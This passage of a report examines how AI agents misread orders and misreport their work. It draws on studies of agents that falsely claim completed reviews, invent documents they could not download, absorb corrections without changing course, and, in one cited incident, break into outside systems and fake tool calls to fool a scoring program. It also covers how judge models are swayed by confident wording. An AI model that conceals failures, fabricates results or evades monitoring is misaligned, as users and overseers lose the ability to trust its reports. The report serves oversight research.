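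For each model, the researchers took the reconstructions in which it had most often caused harm and changed one thing at a time. Without any change, the models caused harm in 85–98% of sessions. When the user's message repeated the rule, they did so in 67–80%. Adding a note after each tool output to name the hazard and its consequence, such as the loss of the live database, reduced harm more. With this note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in one of its 40 sessions, and the other models did so in at most 62%. These rates are high because the researchers chose cases that the models had already failed. In the full set of accidents that involved breaking an explicit instruction, the two GPT models caused no harm and the other three models caused harm in 23–30% of sessions.

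The researchers also had one of the five models, GPT-5.6-sol, read the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It found no session in which the agent named the hazard before acting. In 15 of them, the agent quoted the evidence of the hazard without treating it as a risk, which is close to a correct readback without understanding.

### Military accounts of misread orders

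*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how a military agent could reinterpret a genuine order after receiving it. Many agents alternate between reasoning and acting, and each round of reasoning can change how the agent interprets the order. An enemy who plants false intelligence or deceives a sensor could steer that reasoning toward something the commander never intended. The agent's earlier readback would have been correct, because the agent hadn't yet seen the false data.

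Sahoo also warns of "correction absorption", in which an agent formally accepts a correction but replans so that its behavior barely changes. In an invented scenario, eight drones watch a river crossing, and false sensor data leads three of them to infer that a valuable target is nearby. The commander tells them all to disregard it. Two of the three comply. The third acknowledges the instruction but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the target area. The scenario illustrates the danger but doesn't show whether, or how often, agents behave this way.

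Sahoo proposes a measure for each problem. One compares the intended meaning of a set of test orders with the agent's interpretation of them and averages the differences. Testers need some way to find out how the agent interpreted each order, and if they ask it, they are relying on another readback. The measure for corrections is more useful because it divides the change in the agent's behavior by the change the commander wanted. The third drone would score 0.4 regardless of how it acknowledged the order.

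In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army's research center, Freestone attributes the problem to ordinary language. Everyday sentences are ambiguous and leave much to context. Two people who share a situation can make sense of "She didn't like those and we all know why", but the words alone don't identify who she is, what she disliked or why. Programming languages avoid this by making the programmer state everything explicitly.

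According to Freestone, armed forces have spent centuries making ordinary language more like a programming language by using standard vocabularies, fixed formats for orders, and readback. These measures reduce ambiguity but still depend on soldiers' shared training and culture. Freestone accepts language models for low-stakes work such as summarizing and translating, but recommends against using them for tasks that require high trust or autonomous decisions.

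Part of this argument has weakened. Freestone points out that earlier attempts to program computers in plain English failed, but coding agents now write working software from plain English requests. They can because the model fills in what the request leaves out, so ambiguity remains a problem. A readback that repeats an ambiguous order word for word will be ambiguous in the same way.

### What different forms of readback can reveal

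Suppose an officer in the logistics cell orders an agent to change a convoy's departure to 0900. He means local time, which is three hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), but the agent takes 0900 as UTC and is about to schedule the trucks for noon local time. The kind of readback the officer requires determines whether he finds out before the agent acts.

| Form of readback | What the mistaken agent might reply | What the officer can learn |
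|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | "Change the departure to 0900" | Nothing about the mistake, since an agent that had understood would reply the same |
| Paraphrase | "I'll put the departure back to nine o'clock" | Usually nothing, unless the new wording happens to mention the time zone |
| Structured fields | Record 4471, departure 0900, zone UTC | The wrong zone, if he or a program compares it with the movement plan |
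| Expected end state | "The trucks will leave the motor pool at noon local time" | The mistake, and perhaps other consequences that he didn't want |
| Answer to a question that separates two readings | "1200", when he asks what the motor pool clock will show as the trucks leave | This mistake, but only because he thought to ask about it |

Structured fields force the agent to choose. It can copy "0900" without settling on a time zone, but it has to pick one to fill in a time zone field. Software can then check every field, which a tired officer may not do.

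In *GenCoord*, Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind for pairs of agents that cooperate in Minecraft. One agent sends a proposal that lists its own steps and the steps it wants from its partner. Before either agent acts, software checks the names, items, destinations and order of the steps. Afterward, other checks of the game world confirm that the items changed hands and the product reached the right place. With small models trained for the task, this compact proposal format matched free-form messages in task success and cut the median time to agree by 68.2%.

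The system also gives separate scores for whether the agents did what they agreed and whether they completed the original task. It needs both scores because agents can agree on the wrong division of work and then carry it out perfectly. In one task, the rules specify which agent must build a table. If the agents agree that the other one will build it, they fail the task even if the proposal is well formed and the table ends up in the right chest.

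Many instructions don't fit into fields. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined 14,902 candidate instructions that developers had written for coding agents. Only 13.8% gave a basis for checking compliance from the files and other traces that the agents left behind. An instruction such as "run the linter before committing" (an automatic check of the code) can be clear, yet following it may leave no trace. The study covered checks made after the work, but "be discreet with the depot" would be just as hard to turn into a field beforehand.

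Agents may also be worse at following instructions of that sort. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports on an agent that helped people reflect. The agent followed some of its rules about countable features, such as the length of its replies, but none of its rules about how to behave. For example, it offered validation in roughly a third of its turns, despite an instruction not to.

A statement of the expected end state covers more than fields can, because the agent has to say what its actions will lead to. It would expose the time zone mistake but might not expose a hazard the agent hasn't noticed. The agents that wiped the live database would probably have predicted working software and intact data, which would have reassured the user.

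A question that separates two readings can reveal a misunderstanding, but the officer has to suspect the misunderstanding before he can write the question. The potemkin results are also a reason for caution, since a model can answer one question about a concept correctly and fail the next. The best questions are therefore closely tied to the action, so asking what the clock will show is better than asking the agent to define local time.

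Developers can get closer still by having the surrounding program hold the agent's next tool call until the officer approves it. If the program then executes exactly the call he saw, the agent has no chance to reinterpret the order after he approves it. Wang, Alam and colleagues tested a confirmation step with a simulated user who approved only actions that the task called for. None of the five models caused harm in its 27 sessions. But GPT-5.6-luna completed only 7 of its 27 tasks with the confirmation step, compared with 94 of 234 without a safeguard. A real officer would also get tired, and might approve a call to record 4471 without remembering which convoy that was.

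### The missing experiment

A search found no experiment that required AI agents to read orders back before acting and measured whether they made fewer mistakes. The closest, *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026), tested agents under a program that pushed them to persist with their task. Agents working alone committed violations in 51.4% of runs. The rate fell to 35.4% when they were also told to keep notes on what they were doing, why, and which file, tool result or instruction each decision relied on. It was 25.0% when they had a user who asked them for reasons instead of the added instruction.

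The agents in this experiment wrote down reasons during the task and had to connect each decision with a source, whereas a verbatim readback only repeats an order before the task. The experiment also measured how the agents behaved, not whether a person could have spotted a misunderstanding from their notes. To test readback directly, researchers could give agents orders with two plausible readings, randomly assign the form of readback, let a person correct any mistake it exposed, and then check what the agents had changed.

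## How often AI agents report work they did not do

Researchers have tested agents' completion reports much more thoroughly than their readbacks, and have found many false reports. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described one case to Fortune magazine (Nolan, 2026, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*). A user gave Anthropic's Claude Code 80 files and asked it to go through each one, flag the problems and fix what it could. The agent said it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11.

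A completion report is a false success if the state of the system the agent was supposed to change contradicts it, as when an agent reports a refund that the database has no record of. It is an overclaim if the agent's own record shows that the agent did not do the work, as with the 69 unopened files. If an agent passes on a false confirmation from a faulty booking system, its report is a false success but not an overclaim. If an agent reports checking a file it skipped, its report is an overclaim even if the file turns out to be fine.

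*MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines a misleading report as one where φ_exec(x, τ) < φ_report(x, R). Here x is the user's instruction, τ is the record of what the agent did, and R is its final report. φ_exec is 1 if the record supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as instructed, φ_report is 1 if the report claims or strongly implies completion, and each is otherwise 0. A report is therefore misleading when it claims or strongly implies completion that the record does not support. An agent that fails and admits it scores 0 on both, so its report is faithful.

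### Reports checked against the system

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the state of the systems they were supposed to change. Most of the data came from tau2-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. After each conversation, a program compares the final state of the simulated system with the state the task required.

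The eight models, which included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, failed in 1,730 of 9,876 conversations. Advani used a text search to sort these failures by their closing messages. In 616 of them (36%), the agent claimed to have completed an action. In 753 (44%), it said it couldn't help, passed the customer to a person or asked whether to proceed. The other 361 were ambiguous. A human reader checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5%.

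False successes made up 45% of the failures for the airline and 47% for the retailer, but only 3% (15 of 442) for the telecom company. In the telecom simulation, the customer can also act on the system and check its state. This may discourage false claims, because a customer whose phone still doesn't work can say so before the conversation ends. But Advani cautions that tau2-bench has only one such setting, and that telecom troubleshooting differs from changing a booking in other ways.

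The rate of false successes depended as much on the model as on the setting. They ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. When Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview produced a false success, it tended to reason that the action should have worked, and did not check whether it had.

Advani found a similar pattern in AppWorld, a test in which agents write code to operate simulated personal apps such as email and shopping. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so their reports can be sorted without interpreting their wording. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, agents had recorded "success" in 1,425, or 76%. The models were much older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. The figure leaves out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without recording a status.

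Advani excluded two agent designs because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome. That status, like a compulsory WILCO, gives the user no information about whether the task succeeded.

An agent doing a physical task can look at the result before reporting whether it succeeded. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on 30 simulated robot tasks, such as inserting a graphics card, folding a T-shirt and finding a fake coin with a balance. Each agent used 13 control interfaces, ranging from joint positions to ready-made skills such as picking and placing. An episode ended when the agent declared the task complete, gave up, or ran out of time or turns. A separate program scored the outcome from the recorded movements, and the agent never saw the score.

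Claude said it had completed the task in 82.1% of the episodes it failed, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 70.9%. The published percentages imply 96 false claims in 117 failures for Claude and 78 in 110 for GPT-6 Astra. These were the newest models in any of the studies, so the problem has persisted through several generations of models.

The agents usually had the evidence they needed. For 23 of the tasks, Bai and colleagues showed a judge model only the final camera images that the agent had already received. The judge recognized the failure in 70.2% of Claude's false claims and 80.9% of GPT-6 Astra's. For GPT-6 Astra, the judge was the same model in a fresh session, so poor vision is an unlikely explanation. These detection rates would mean less if the judge also rejected many tasks that the agents had completed. Claude made 69.7% of its false claims without looking at the scene again, and GPT-6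 Astra made 92.1% that way.

Telling agents when an action had failed made little difference to how often they declared failed tasks complete. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks after each grasp and placement, which agreed with human labels 88.6% of the time. The published percentages imply that, without the checks, 16 of 60 episodes failed and the agents declared completion in 14 of them. When the checks reported failed actions to the agent, 16 of 60 episodes again failed and the agents declared completion in 13, a difference that could easily be chance. Automatic retries lowered the share of failed episodes declared complete to 75%, but only two of 32 corrections recovered a failed grasp, and the agents completed slightly fewer tasks overall.

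A task can fail even if every action succeeds. A program that Claude wrote for a real robot placed three dominoes without checking the spacing between them, then declared the task complete. A check on each placement could pass even if the dominoes were too far apart to knock each other over.

### Reports checked against the agent's own record

Reviewing files doesn't have to change a database or leave any other final state to inspect, so a claim such as "I reviewed every file" can be tested only by checking what the agent opened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) makes this check using OverclaimBench, a set of five review tasks. The agents had to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vet mathematical proofs, audit a billing service for security problems, review a computing infrastructure, and decide whether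 a payments service was ready for release.

Twelve models each attempted every task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs. The files fit within every model's context limit, so no agent had to skip any for lack of space. The prompts also asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review, which gave it a natural place to mention any gaps.

The test was lenient, since a file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the results of the agent's tool calls. Agents still left at least one file entirely unread in 774 runs (67.9%). They claimed a complete review in 409 of these incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Those groups made up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, with a range from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

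The models' reports were misleading in different ways. Grok-4.6 claimed a complete review in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but it did not mention the gap in another 54. Claude Opus 5 claimed a complete review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs and disclosed the gap in the other 25. If Smyth and colleagues had counted only explicit false claims, Grok would have looked like the most honest model in the test.

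Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the material. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read at least part of every file. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had received all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't.

Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 76.8% of the defects, more than any other group, partly because many admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were harder to find. But by admitting it, they warned the user not to treat the review as complete.

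Many agents can hand parts of a job to subagents and combine their results. Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models another 1,200 times, requiring delegation in half of the runs and prohibiting it in the rest. Agents covered every file more often when they had to delegate. But when their reviews in those runs were incomplete, the agents did not disclose this in 83–100% of their reports, depending on the model. An agent can repeat a subagent's claim without checking it, and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can do this.

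These rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files with evidence scattered across them, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made Anthropic's models look worse than they would on other tasks.

### Orders that an agent cannot carry out

Every OverclaimBench task was feasible, so an agent could avoid a false report by doing the work. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 and Llama 3.1, on 200 tasks with a built-in obstacle that an honest agent would report. In some tasks, the tool for reading a file was broken or the file didn't contain the necessary information. In others, the agent couldn't open the right file but could open a similar one, or it had to download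 a document without a download tool. The rest required a document that did not exist online.

When the reading tool was broken, the models failed to report it in an average of 62.5% of tasks. When the file was irrelevant, they answered as if it supported them in an average of 76.4%. When the document didn't exist, they made up its contents about 45% of the time. In one example, a user asks for the World Health Organization's *World Malaria Report 2023*, which the agent finds it can't download. The agent writes the contents itself, saves them in a file and reports that the download succeeded. This is worse than a false "done" because a user who checks will find a file with the right name.

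GPT-5 never fabricated a nonexistent document, but it failed to report a missing download tool in 72.5% of the tasks that tested this. A model's honesty about one obstacle may therefore be weak evidence of how it will handle another.

Guo and colleagues also tried explicitly instructing agents to be honest, and the rate of concealed failures fell from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi-k2 and from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM-4.5. Giving agents a tool for reporting failure reduced concealment of a broken reading tool from 92.5% to 25.0%, but concealment of a missing download tool only from 97.5% to 87.5%. The reporting tool works much like CANTCO, a refusal code on military data links, so such a code seems to help agents report some obstacles much more than others.

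Requiring a specific answer format raised GLM-4.5's concealment rate from 52.5% to 87.5%. Perhaps a fixed format pushes the model to fill every field. A form for reporting a convoy's departure time should therefore include an option for "could not read the record".

### Why 2% and 80% can both be right

Researchers who examined 8,600 coding sessions from real use found severe misstatements of success in only about 2% of them. This figure is not directly comparable with the 80% from OverclaimBench, because it is a share of all sessions, including those in which the agent did everything the user wanted, while the 80% is a share of incomplete reviews only. Every rate in the laboratory studies would also be lower if it were calculated over all runs.

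| Setting | Runs | Failed or incomplete | Share of those with a false or misleading report | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service (Advani) | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail customer service (Advani) | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom customer service (Advani) | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| File review, 12 models (Smyth and colleagues) | 1,140 | 774 | 80% | 55% |
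| Robot tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 (Bai and colleagues) | 390 | 117 | 82% | 25% |
| Robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra (Bai and colleagues) | 390 | 110 | 71% | 20% |

For the file reviews, however, the denominator explains only part of the difference, since 55% is still far more than 2%. Much of the rest probably comes from the choice of tasks. Smyth and colleagues picked long reviews that agents tended to leave unfinished, while people also give coding agents many short, easy jobs. The 2% figure includes only severe cases, in which the agent's conduct was blatant or the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code going into live use. The researchers behind the 2% figure also found it hard to detect omissions in real sessions, whereas OverclaimBench counts every omission the agent failed to disclose.

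The two figures could be consistent, as an invented example shows. Suppose agents left 5% of ordinary sessions incomplete and gave misleading reports on 80% of those, and half of the misleading reports were severe. Severe cases would then make up 2% of all sessions.

An agent can make fewer false reports while misreporting a larger share of its failures. When Claude controlled a robot one action at a time through three of the interfaces in RUIBench, it failed in 38 of 90 episodes and declared completion in 27 of them. When it could write short programs that combined several actions and checked the scene along the way, it failed in 22 and declared completion in 19 of those. The share of failures it misreported rose from 71% to 86%, while the number of false reports fell by eight.

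A user who reads "done" doesn't know whether the task failed, so the more useful figure is the share of completion claims that are false. In the robot tests, 26.0% of Claude's completion claims and 21.8% of GPT-6 Astra's were false.

None of these studies tested a military agent. The airline simulation is the most like the convoy order, because its agents also changed bookings in a database. An AI summary of the day's aircraft movements is more like a file review. But an officer can't assume either rate holds for a military system, because Advani found large differences between models on the same tasks, and between settings for the same set of models.

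A logistics unit could measure how often its own agent reports work it did not do by giving it orders on a copy of the movement system and comparing each report with the records. An agent that failed as often as those in Advani's customer service data would need nearly 600 orders to produce 100 failures. If 45 of those 100 failures ended in a false "done", the margin of error would still be about ten percentage points in either direction. Including some impossible orders would produce failures faster, but the unit would have to report those results separately, because agents may handle an impossible order differently from a feasible order that they get wrong.

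### Error, unchecked assumption and deception

An agent may falsely report that it finished a task because it misread a confirmation, or because it assumed a command worked and never checked. It may also have seen evidence of failure and reported success to deceive the user. Clearer tool messages should reduce misreadings, and a required check should catch bad assumptions, but an agent that deceives its user might misreport the check too.

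Comparing reports with outcomes, as Advani did, identifies false reports but usually can't show how they arose. The reasoning that Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview wrote suggests that, at least for that model, they came from unchecked assumptions.

OverclaimBench largely rules out one innocent explanation, that a tool misled the agent. If an agent never received a line from a file, no tool result suggested that it had read the file, although it could be repeating a subagent's false claim. Smyth and colleagues defined overclaiming so that they wouldn't have to infer intent.

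The robot study gives more direct evidence of unchecked assumptions because it records whether the agent looked at the scene again before declaring success, which it usually didn't. But the images the agent already had often showed the failure, so many agents must also have overlooked or misread evidence. Bai and colleagues can't tell from this whether an agent recognized the failure and concealed it.

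Guo and colleagues describe the behavior as deception, and their study has the best evidence that agents recognize a failure before they conceal it. In the records, agents often identify the obstacle and then decide to substitute or invent something. In one example, the agent writes in its reasoning, which the user can't see, that the file doesn't seem to exist online and that it will create the contents. It then tells the user it has finished the task.

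This shows that the agent had the relevant information when it wrote the false report, but intent is harder to establish. A model might invent a file because training taught it to produce a finished result, without aiming to mislead the user. Its written reasoning may also leave out some of what caused its behavior. Xu and colleagues built on the same tasks but treat a false report as a mismatch with the record, not as proof of intent to deceive.

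Xu and colleagues looked inside three smaller open models instead. They trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict misleading reports from the models' internal activations. When the probe indicated a high risk, the program told the agent to compare its progress or draft report with its record. This reduced misleading reports by 40.6% on average. If a reminder to check is enough to correct a report, the cause was more likely carelessness than a settled aim to deceive, though a model might also become more honest because the prompt suggests that someone is watching. (Their dataset contains 940 misleading reports in 3,210 episodes, but they resampled the data to balance it, so this isn't an estimate of how often agents mislead.)

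The clearest evidence of deliberate deception comes from an unusual incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Smyth and colleagues relate that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that agents expected the test's scoring program to inspect their records and tried out ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls, which are hard to explain as careless assumptions. But the agents were trying to fool a scoring program in a hacking test, and it's unclear how often an agent doing routine office work would do the same.

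### Proposed causes in training

Most explanations of false reports begin with how developers reward models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. If it can't distinguish a convincing report from completed work, a false "done" scores as high as a true one, and an honest "I read 11 of the 80 files" may score lower than either.

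Smyth and colleagues offer two versions of this idea. In the first, graders reward false reports during training, so the model learns to make them. In the second, the training tasks are so easy that the model always does the work it reports. A model that has learned to finish tasks then behaves the same during training as one that has learned to say they are finished. The difference appears only when a user assigns a task so long or tedious that claiming to have done it takes much less effort than doing it.

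Smyth and colleagues did not test either version. They cite OpenAI's account of o3, a 2025 model that made false claims about its actions. OpenAI blamed graders that had rewarded successful-looking attempts. That diagnosis deserves some weight because OpenAI can see its training data and graders, but it isn't a controlled experiment. Smyth and colleagues also cite research in which training on human ratings made models better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in accuracy. That makes the first version plausible, though the researchers didn't measure reports of completed work.

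A better test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks. The grader would see only the final report from one copy and the full record of tool calls from the other. If the first copy overclaimed much more often, the grader's limited view would be a likely cause.

The evidence is mixed on whether false reports are more common on harder tasks, as they should be if models claim completion because the work takes a lot of effort. According to Smyth and colleagues, METR found that cheating was concentrated on its hardest tasks. In Advani's AppWorld data, however, the share of failures with a recorded status that were falsely reported as successes fell from 88.2% on the easiest tasks to 70.1% on the hardest. The two findings may not conflict, since cheating on a test and misreporting a failure are different behaviors, and Advani's models were much older. Still, the AppWorld result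 is not what we would expect if false reports simply increased with difficulty.

Others point to the cost of running models. Aditya Singhal, who works on AI agents at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders used to favor long answers, which made models wordy and expensive to run. Developers then rewarded brevity, and he thinks pushing this too far makes models quietly do less than users ask. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also said that developers train models to solve problems without using too much computing power. Both men offered informed opinions but no experiments. Their explanations may better account for why an agent stops after 11 files than for why it then claims to have read 80.

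Guo and colleagues suggest that agents also misreport their work because tool errors reach them as ordinary text, which nothing forces them to act on. This has some experimental support, because adding a tool for reporting failure changed the agents' behavior without retraining. But many agents still concealed their failures when they had the tool, so weak error signals can't be the whole explanation.

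OpenAI tried to correct the problem in o3 by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues later tested three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after that change. The models claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and gave a misleading report in 93.6%. Nobody has compared these models with versions that didn't receive the training, so it may still have helped. It may also have taught them to admit that a task is impossible, but not that they stopped halfway through one they could have finished.

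## What makes evidence of execution independent of the agent

Early in the Second World War, British bomber crews returning from night raids on Germany told intelligence officers whether they had bombed their targets, and the Royal Air Force had few ways to check. In the summer of 1941, an aide to Winston Churchill assigned David Bensusan-Butt, a young economist, to compare crews' claims with photographs. His findings, known as the Butt Report, show how far sincere completion reports can be from the truth. The objections to his method also help explain what makes evidence independent of the people, or the AI agent, whose work it concerns.

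### Crews' claims and photographs

Butt examined about 650 photographs from 100 raids between June 2 and July 25, 1941. The bombers' cameras took them around the time of bomb release, and a separate unit at RAF Medmenham interpreted them. Among crews who claimed to have attacked their target, about one in three had come within five miles of it. The share was two in three over French ports, one in four over Germany as a whole, and one in ten over the Ruhr, an industrial region. On moonless nights it was one in fifteen. Of all aircraft sent, including those that never claimed an attack, one in five came within five miles of the target, according to *Bomber Command in Crisis, 1941–42 Part I* (2015), an unsigned history.

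Most of these crews probably believed what they reported. Robert Kee, a pilot who later became a historian, wrote in his diary that he had bombed "what we hoped was Hanover". A lost crew bombed the wrong place and then reported the attack based on the same mistaken belief about where it had been. An AI agent that changes the wrong convoy's record may likewise report that it changed the right one, because the same mistake affects both the change and the report.

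Charles Portal, the head of the air force, objected that the weather had been poor and that the photographs covered only a tenth of the sorties. He also argued that inexperienced navigators had probably taken their pictures too long after releasing the bombs. *Bomber Command in Crisis, 1941–42 Part I* considers this last point almost certainly right, because the camera was hard to operate over a defended target. At 180 miles an hour, a bomber covers three miles a minute, so a late photograph could make an accurate crew appear to have missed by miles.

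But Bomber Command's own researchers reviewed the next three months and found that only 15% of aircraft had bombed within five miles of the target. The command had also checked photographs in April and June, and both times found the crews' reports far too optimistic. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* credits the Butt Report with helping to bring major change to British bombing doctrine, although the air force already had much of the evidence. The command's researchers were able to reach an unwelcome result about their own organization because they relied on photographs instead of the crews' word.

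### Observers who did not fire the shot

Artillery crews usually can't see what they are shooting at, so armies have someone else watch the target. In American procedure, a forward observer who can see the target sends its location to the fire direction center, which calculates the gun settings. The center tells the observer "shot" when a round is on its way and "splash" about five seconds before it should land. The observer watches the explosion, sends a correction such as "add 200", and describes the result at the end of the mission.

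"Shot" is the firing unit's report of its own action. "Splash" helps the observer connect an explosion with a particular round, which matters when several batteries are firing into the same valley. Only the observer reports where the round landed.

Battle damage assessment applies this division of labor to air and missile strikes. Pilots' accounts and video from weapons provide early information, but intelligence analysts also use satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources. Under American doctrine, they assess physical damage, then whether the target can still function, then the effect on the larger system it belongs to. A bomb may tear the roof off a radar station without damaging the radar. Disabling the radar may barely weaken the enemy's air defenses if a neighboring station covers the same area.

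### Five conditions

The same concerns apply to an officer who wants to know whether an agent carried out an order. Evidence of execution is independent of the agent if it meets five conditions:

1. It originates outside the agent.
2. The agent cannot alter it, except by carrying out the order.
3. It concerns this order, not a similar one.
4. It dates from after the action.
5. It shows the change the officer wanted, not just a command to make that change.

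We can test whether all five are necessary by dropping each in turn and looking for a case where the evidence misleads even though the other four hold. The order to move a convoy's departure from 0600 to 0900 provides a case for each.

Suppose the agent writes "departure changed to 0900" in a log that nobody can edit afterward. The entry names the right convoy, was written after the attempted change, and describes the result the officer wanted. It is still not independent evidence, because it came from the agent. A digital signature would not help, since it shows who wrote the entry, not whether it is true.

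Evidence that originates outside the agent can still be open to tampering. A database may keep its own history of changes, but an agent with an administrator's account could edit that history. Investigators have found agents falsifying records of their own actions.

The exception in condition 2 is necessary because the agent must be able to write to the departure record. If the order is to make the record show 0900, the agent can produce that entry only by doing what the officer asked. If the order is to get the trucks on the road, the same record is much weaker evidence, because the agent could enter "departed" while the trucks are still in the yard.

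A genuine record showing 0900 may belong to another convoy, or it may show a change that a clerk made before the agent started. Who made the change matters to a developer measuring the agent's reliability, though perhaps not to an officer who only wants the trucks to leave at 0900. The developer can find out by reading the record before and after the task and checking which account changed it.

Old evidence can mislead even if nobody has tampered with it. Suppose the convoy was originally due to leave at 0900, and yesterday the cell moved the departure to 0600. A saved copy of the original record would show 0900 whether or not the agent had changed the time back. Many databases run queries on copies that lag slightly behind the main one, so a check needs to read the current record.

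Finally, a mail server's log may show that the server accepted the agent's notice to the depot. The log can meet the other four conditions and still not show that anyone at the depot received the notice. The valve light at Three Mile Island had the same defect because it showed whether the valve had been signaled to close, not whether it had closed.

Butt's photographs met these conditions only in part. A crew could not choose what the ground looked like, but it decided when to take the picture. The photograph also showed roughly where the aircraft was, not what its bombs hit, so it was more useful for refuting a claim than for confirming one. A picture of open country 20 miles from Essen was strong evidence that the crew had missed Essen, but a picture of Essen did not show whether the bombs had damaged anything important.

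### Ranking what an officer can look at

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, calls an agent's work verifiable if evidence "outside the model's own narrative" can establish that it succeeded. The review argues that a check should compare the observed state of the world with the objective, not merely ask the same model whether it succeeded. It also concludes that developers have been more convincing in expanding what agents can do than in showing that the results can be verified.

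The usual sources of evidence differ in how many of the conditions they meet. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Does it originate outside the agent? | Can the agent alter it? | What it can show about the convoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's message | No | Yes, since the agent writes it | What the agent claims |
| The agent's log | In part, if the surrounding program records tool calls and replies | Yes, if the agent can write to the log | Which commands the agent sent and what came back |
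| A second model's reading of the log | No more than the log does | Yes, if the agent can change the log or sway the reader with its wording | What the second model infers from the log |
| A reply from the changed system | Yes | Not if the reply goes straight to the officer | That the database reported accepting or making the change |
| A fresh query of the system's state | Yes | Only by changing the record itself, if the query bypasses the agent | The departure time now in the record |
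| An outside sensor | Yes | Usually not | Whether trucks passed the gate at 0900 |

The best source of evidence also depends on what the officer ordered. A gate camera provides the strongest evidence that trucks left, but if he ordered only a change to a database record, a fresh query is better because the camera can't show the record. With any source, he also has to check that the evidence is recent and concerns the right convoy.

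### A second model that reads the log

The log of a long task can run to many pages, so developers often ask another language model, called a judge, to read it and decide whether the agent succeeded. The judge is separate from the agent, but its only evidence is the log. If a booking system replied "OK" without changing anything, the judge reads the same "OK" that the agent received.

Advani tested five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 295 records of simulated customer service, about a third of which were false successes. Each judge worked under five sets of instructions. In three, it saw the full record, the record without the agent's closing message, or only the customer's requests and the tools' outputs. In the other two, it had to work through a checklist or go through the conversation turn by turn.

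Advani measured the judges by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

The best combination of judge and instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without access to the closing message, scored 0.640, so it would have ranked the pair wrongly about 36 times in 100. When Advani also gave three of the judges the test's specification of the correct result, which the agent had never seen, Claude scored 0.632. A lack of information about the task therefore doesn't seem to be the main problem.

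The agents' confident language swayed the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated conversations with phrases such as "successfully" as 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than conversations in which the agent admitted failure. When Advani compared only failed conversations, the judges usually found agents that admitted failure more suspicious than agents that falsely claimed success. A judge that rated by outcome would have scored both about the same.

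Advani also reports a best score of 0.54 on AppWorld, where the judges saw sequences of software calls but no closing message. That result is less informative than it looks because all 200 runs had failed, and the test measured whether judges could tell agents that had claimed success from agents that had admitted failure. A judge that correctly answered "not completed" every time, with equal confidence, would have scored 0.5.

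A much simpler program did better on the customer service records. Advani trained it on conversations with known outcomes to recognize wording that tends to accompany false success, and it scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. A supervisor who reviewed the 10% of conversations the program rated most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge's ratings. But half of the program's alerts would be false alarms, and its score fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

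Both methods are still vulnerable to the agent's choice of words. When Advani rewrote the closing messages of honest failures in a confident style, the verdicts of judges and trained programs changed in roughly 20–25% of cases. A trained program can help a supervisor decide which conversations to examine first, but Advani recommends checking the system's state directly when the stakes are high.

The judges date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may read logs more carefully, but they can't recover a fact that the log doesn't contain. Better evidence also helps, since judges that saw camera images of failed robot tasks recognized most of the agents' false claims.

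### Asking the system that was supposed to change

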